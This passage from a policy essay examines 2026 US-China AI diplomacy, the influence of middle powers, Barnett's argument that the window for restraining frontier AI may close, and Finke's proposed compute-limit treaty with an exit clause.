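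President Trump answered in his own UN speech that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Albanese denied that this had set back the countries that wanted guardrails. He said only "We'll wait and see" about the coming meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China (AAP News' *'Wait and see'*).

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted limits at the White House on 24 September. Two days later, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

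The leaders met again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. APEC's members include Singapore, New Zealand, Australia and Canada. On 17 November the Chinese chair of the officials' talks said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met Xi that day. The next day he warned that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk" to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. He proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. Canada's account of the meeting says the leaders agreed to cooperate more closely but mentions no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)).

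On 19 November, Trump again opposed global AI rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

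That promise concerns how armed forces use AI. Even if both governments keep it, it would not delay a training run or require anyone to test a model.

### Whether smaller countries shaped those talks

A smaller country's influence is hard to find in these results. The September declaration called for AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control", and Xi used similar words in Shenzhen. But China had already called for human control of AI in a 2023 governance proposal, and the two powers had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

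The timing is also evidence that Carney did not influence the incident channel, since the two powers announced it almost eight weeks before his speech. His idea of sharing lessons is still only a proposal, but it might extend such exchanges to more countries and help those that learn about incidents late, as Australia did.

Trump's position on global rules was the same in November as in September, but a few months is too short for a fair test, and smaller countries may have had some influence in private. Both superpowers had voted for some version of Ireland's proposal by 1961, although a historian judging it in early 1959 would have called it a failure.

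The two powers also differ about what they would discuss. Xi has publicly called for safety cooperation, which gives smaller countries a chance to engage Beijing. But China gives up little by calling for cooperation while Washington refuses, so the call is weak evidence that Xi would accept inspectors in Chinese data centres.

Britain may get the next chance to bring the great powers into an agreement, because it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. By December, Krasodomski (2026) had argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain should use the presidency to seek guardrails against losing control of AI, but would need both the United States and China. The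 G20 includes both, unlike the coalition that Conjecture and ControlAI propose. Most small states are not members, although hosts often invite Singapore.

### Why the two powers matter most, and why time may be short

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, thinks restraint could rest on an agreement between the United States and China, because they lead in AI and are the dominant powers. He expects each to bring in its allies (*The Closing Window*, Barnett, 2026). Middle powers' behaviour gives that expectation some support. The EU joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain programme, in June 2026 despite France's initial opposition, and Brookings finds that middle powers tend to side with the United States when they have not built a framework of their own.

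Barnett warns that such an agreement would be harder to reach if more countries developed frontier AI or fewer countries sided with either power. This is a problem for middle powers that want independence, because the joint model Leicht describes in *The Moonshot* would give Washington and Beijing another developer to bring into the agreement.

He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse and another six difficult. For example, chips could spread to too many places for inspectors to find, or a developer could train a dangerous model. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

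Better algorithms could also defeat a limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 chips unmonitored. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 16 chips would be enough to train it in the same amount of time about eight years from now at the slowest rate, or about two years from now at the fastest. Partly because that range is so wide, Barnett cannot say when it will be too late, and he advises governments to act early.

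Politics may prevent an agreement. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that coordination on AI was close to impossible for now, and that governments should prepare to act together after an AI-driven crisis. If Barnett is right, the crisis could come too late, for instance if it began with a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A smaller accident might frighten leaders while they could still act, but governments can't rely on that happening.

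Smaller countries can prepare for either case. They can draft an agreement and test inspection methods before a crisis; Ireland had its text ready before the Cuban missile crisis. They can also track the chips on their territory. Barnett notes that the number in smaller countries is growing quickly, and he would rather have small buyers rent computing power from large data centres than own chips. Singapore could follow this advice without waiting for either power, though doing so would make it more dependent on foreign suppliers.

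### An agreement that can end

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, asks how a limit on frontier AI should end, because governments may refuse to join if they cannot see a way out. He assumes China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model. Estonia would then be one of the first members, but New Zealand and Singapore would not.

He looked at earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none sets out conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most say only how an unhappy member can leave. He proposes instead that:

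- the limit lasts five years, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax it;
- the conditions cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society;
- if members cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the limit by two years or end it;
- a member can leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The plan resembles the ozone treaties, in which governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem and in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that caused it. But Finke would impose the limit first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

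He acknowledges that a fixed end date has a serious disadvantage, because developers could spend the five years preparing for it. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would be buying almost 100 times as much computing power each quarter when the limit ended as when it began. Growth might slow if nobody could use the chips for large training runs, but even a fraction of that increase could produce a sudden jump in capability.

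Countries outside the agreement are the main reason for the exit clause. Finke imagines one of them getting enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so he would require that much notice. Without such a country, he would not recommend an exit clause.

Countries with room for a large data centre have more influence than their size suggests. If Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates stayed out of an agreement and accepted AI chips, either could give Washington or Beijing a reason to leave. Joining would make the agreement more stable, and they could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to existing models. New Zealand would have less to bargain with, because fewer people would expect it to build a frontier data centre.

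Members' influence would also depend on the voting rules. If every member had to approve the conditions for relaxing the limit, Estonia's consent would count as much as China's. But Finke suggests that if unanimity looks unlikely, a chosen group of members could decide, and the great powers would probably not choose Estonia.

He also recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they fear and which safeguards they trust. He expects many contradictory answers at first, but perhaps some unexpected agreement. Singapore has already hosted scientists from both countries and could run the survey now, without either government's permission.
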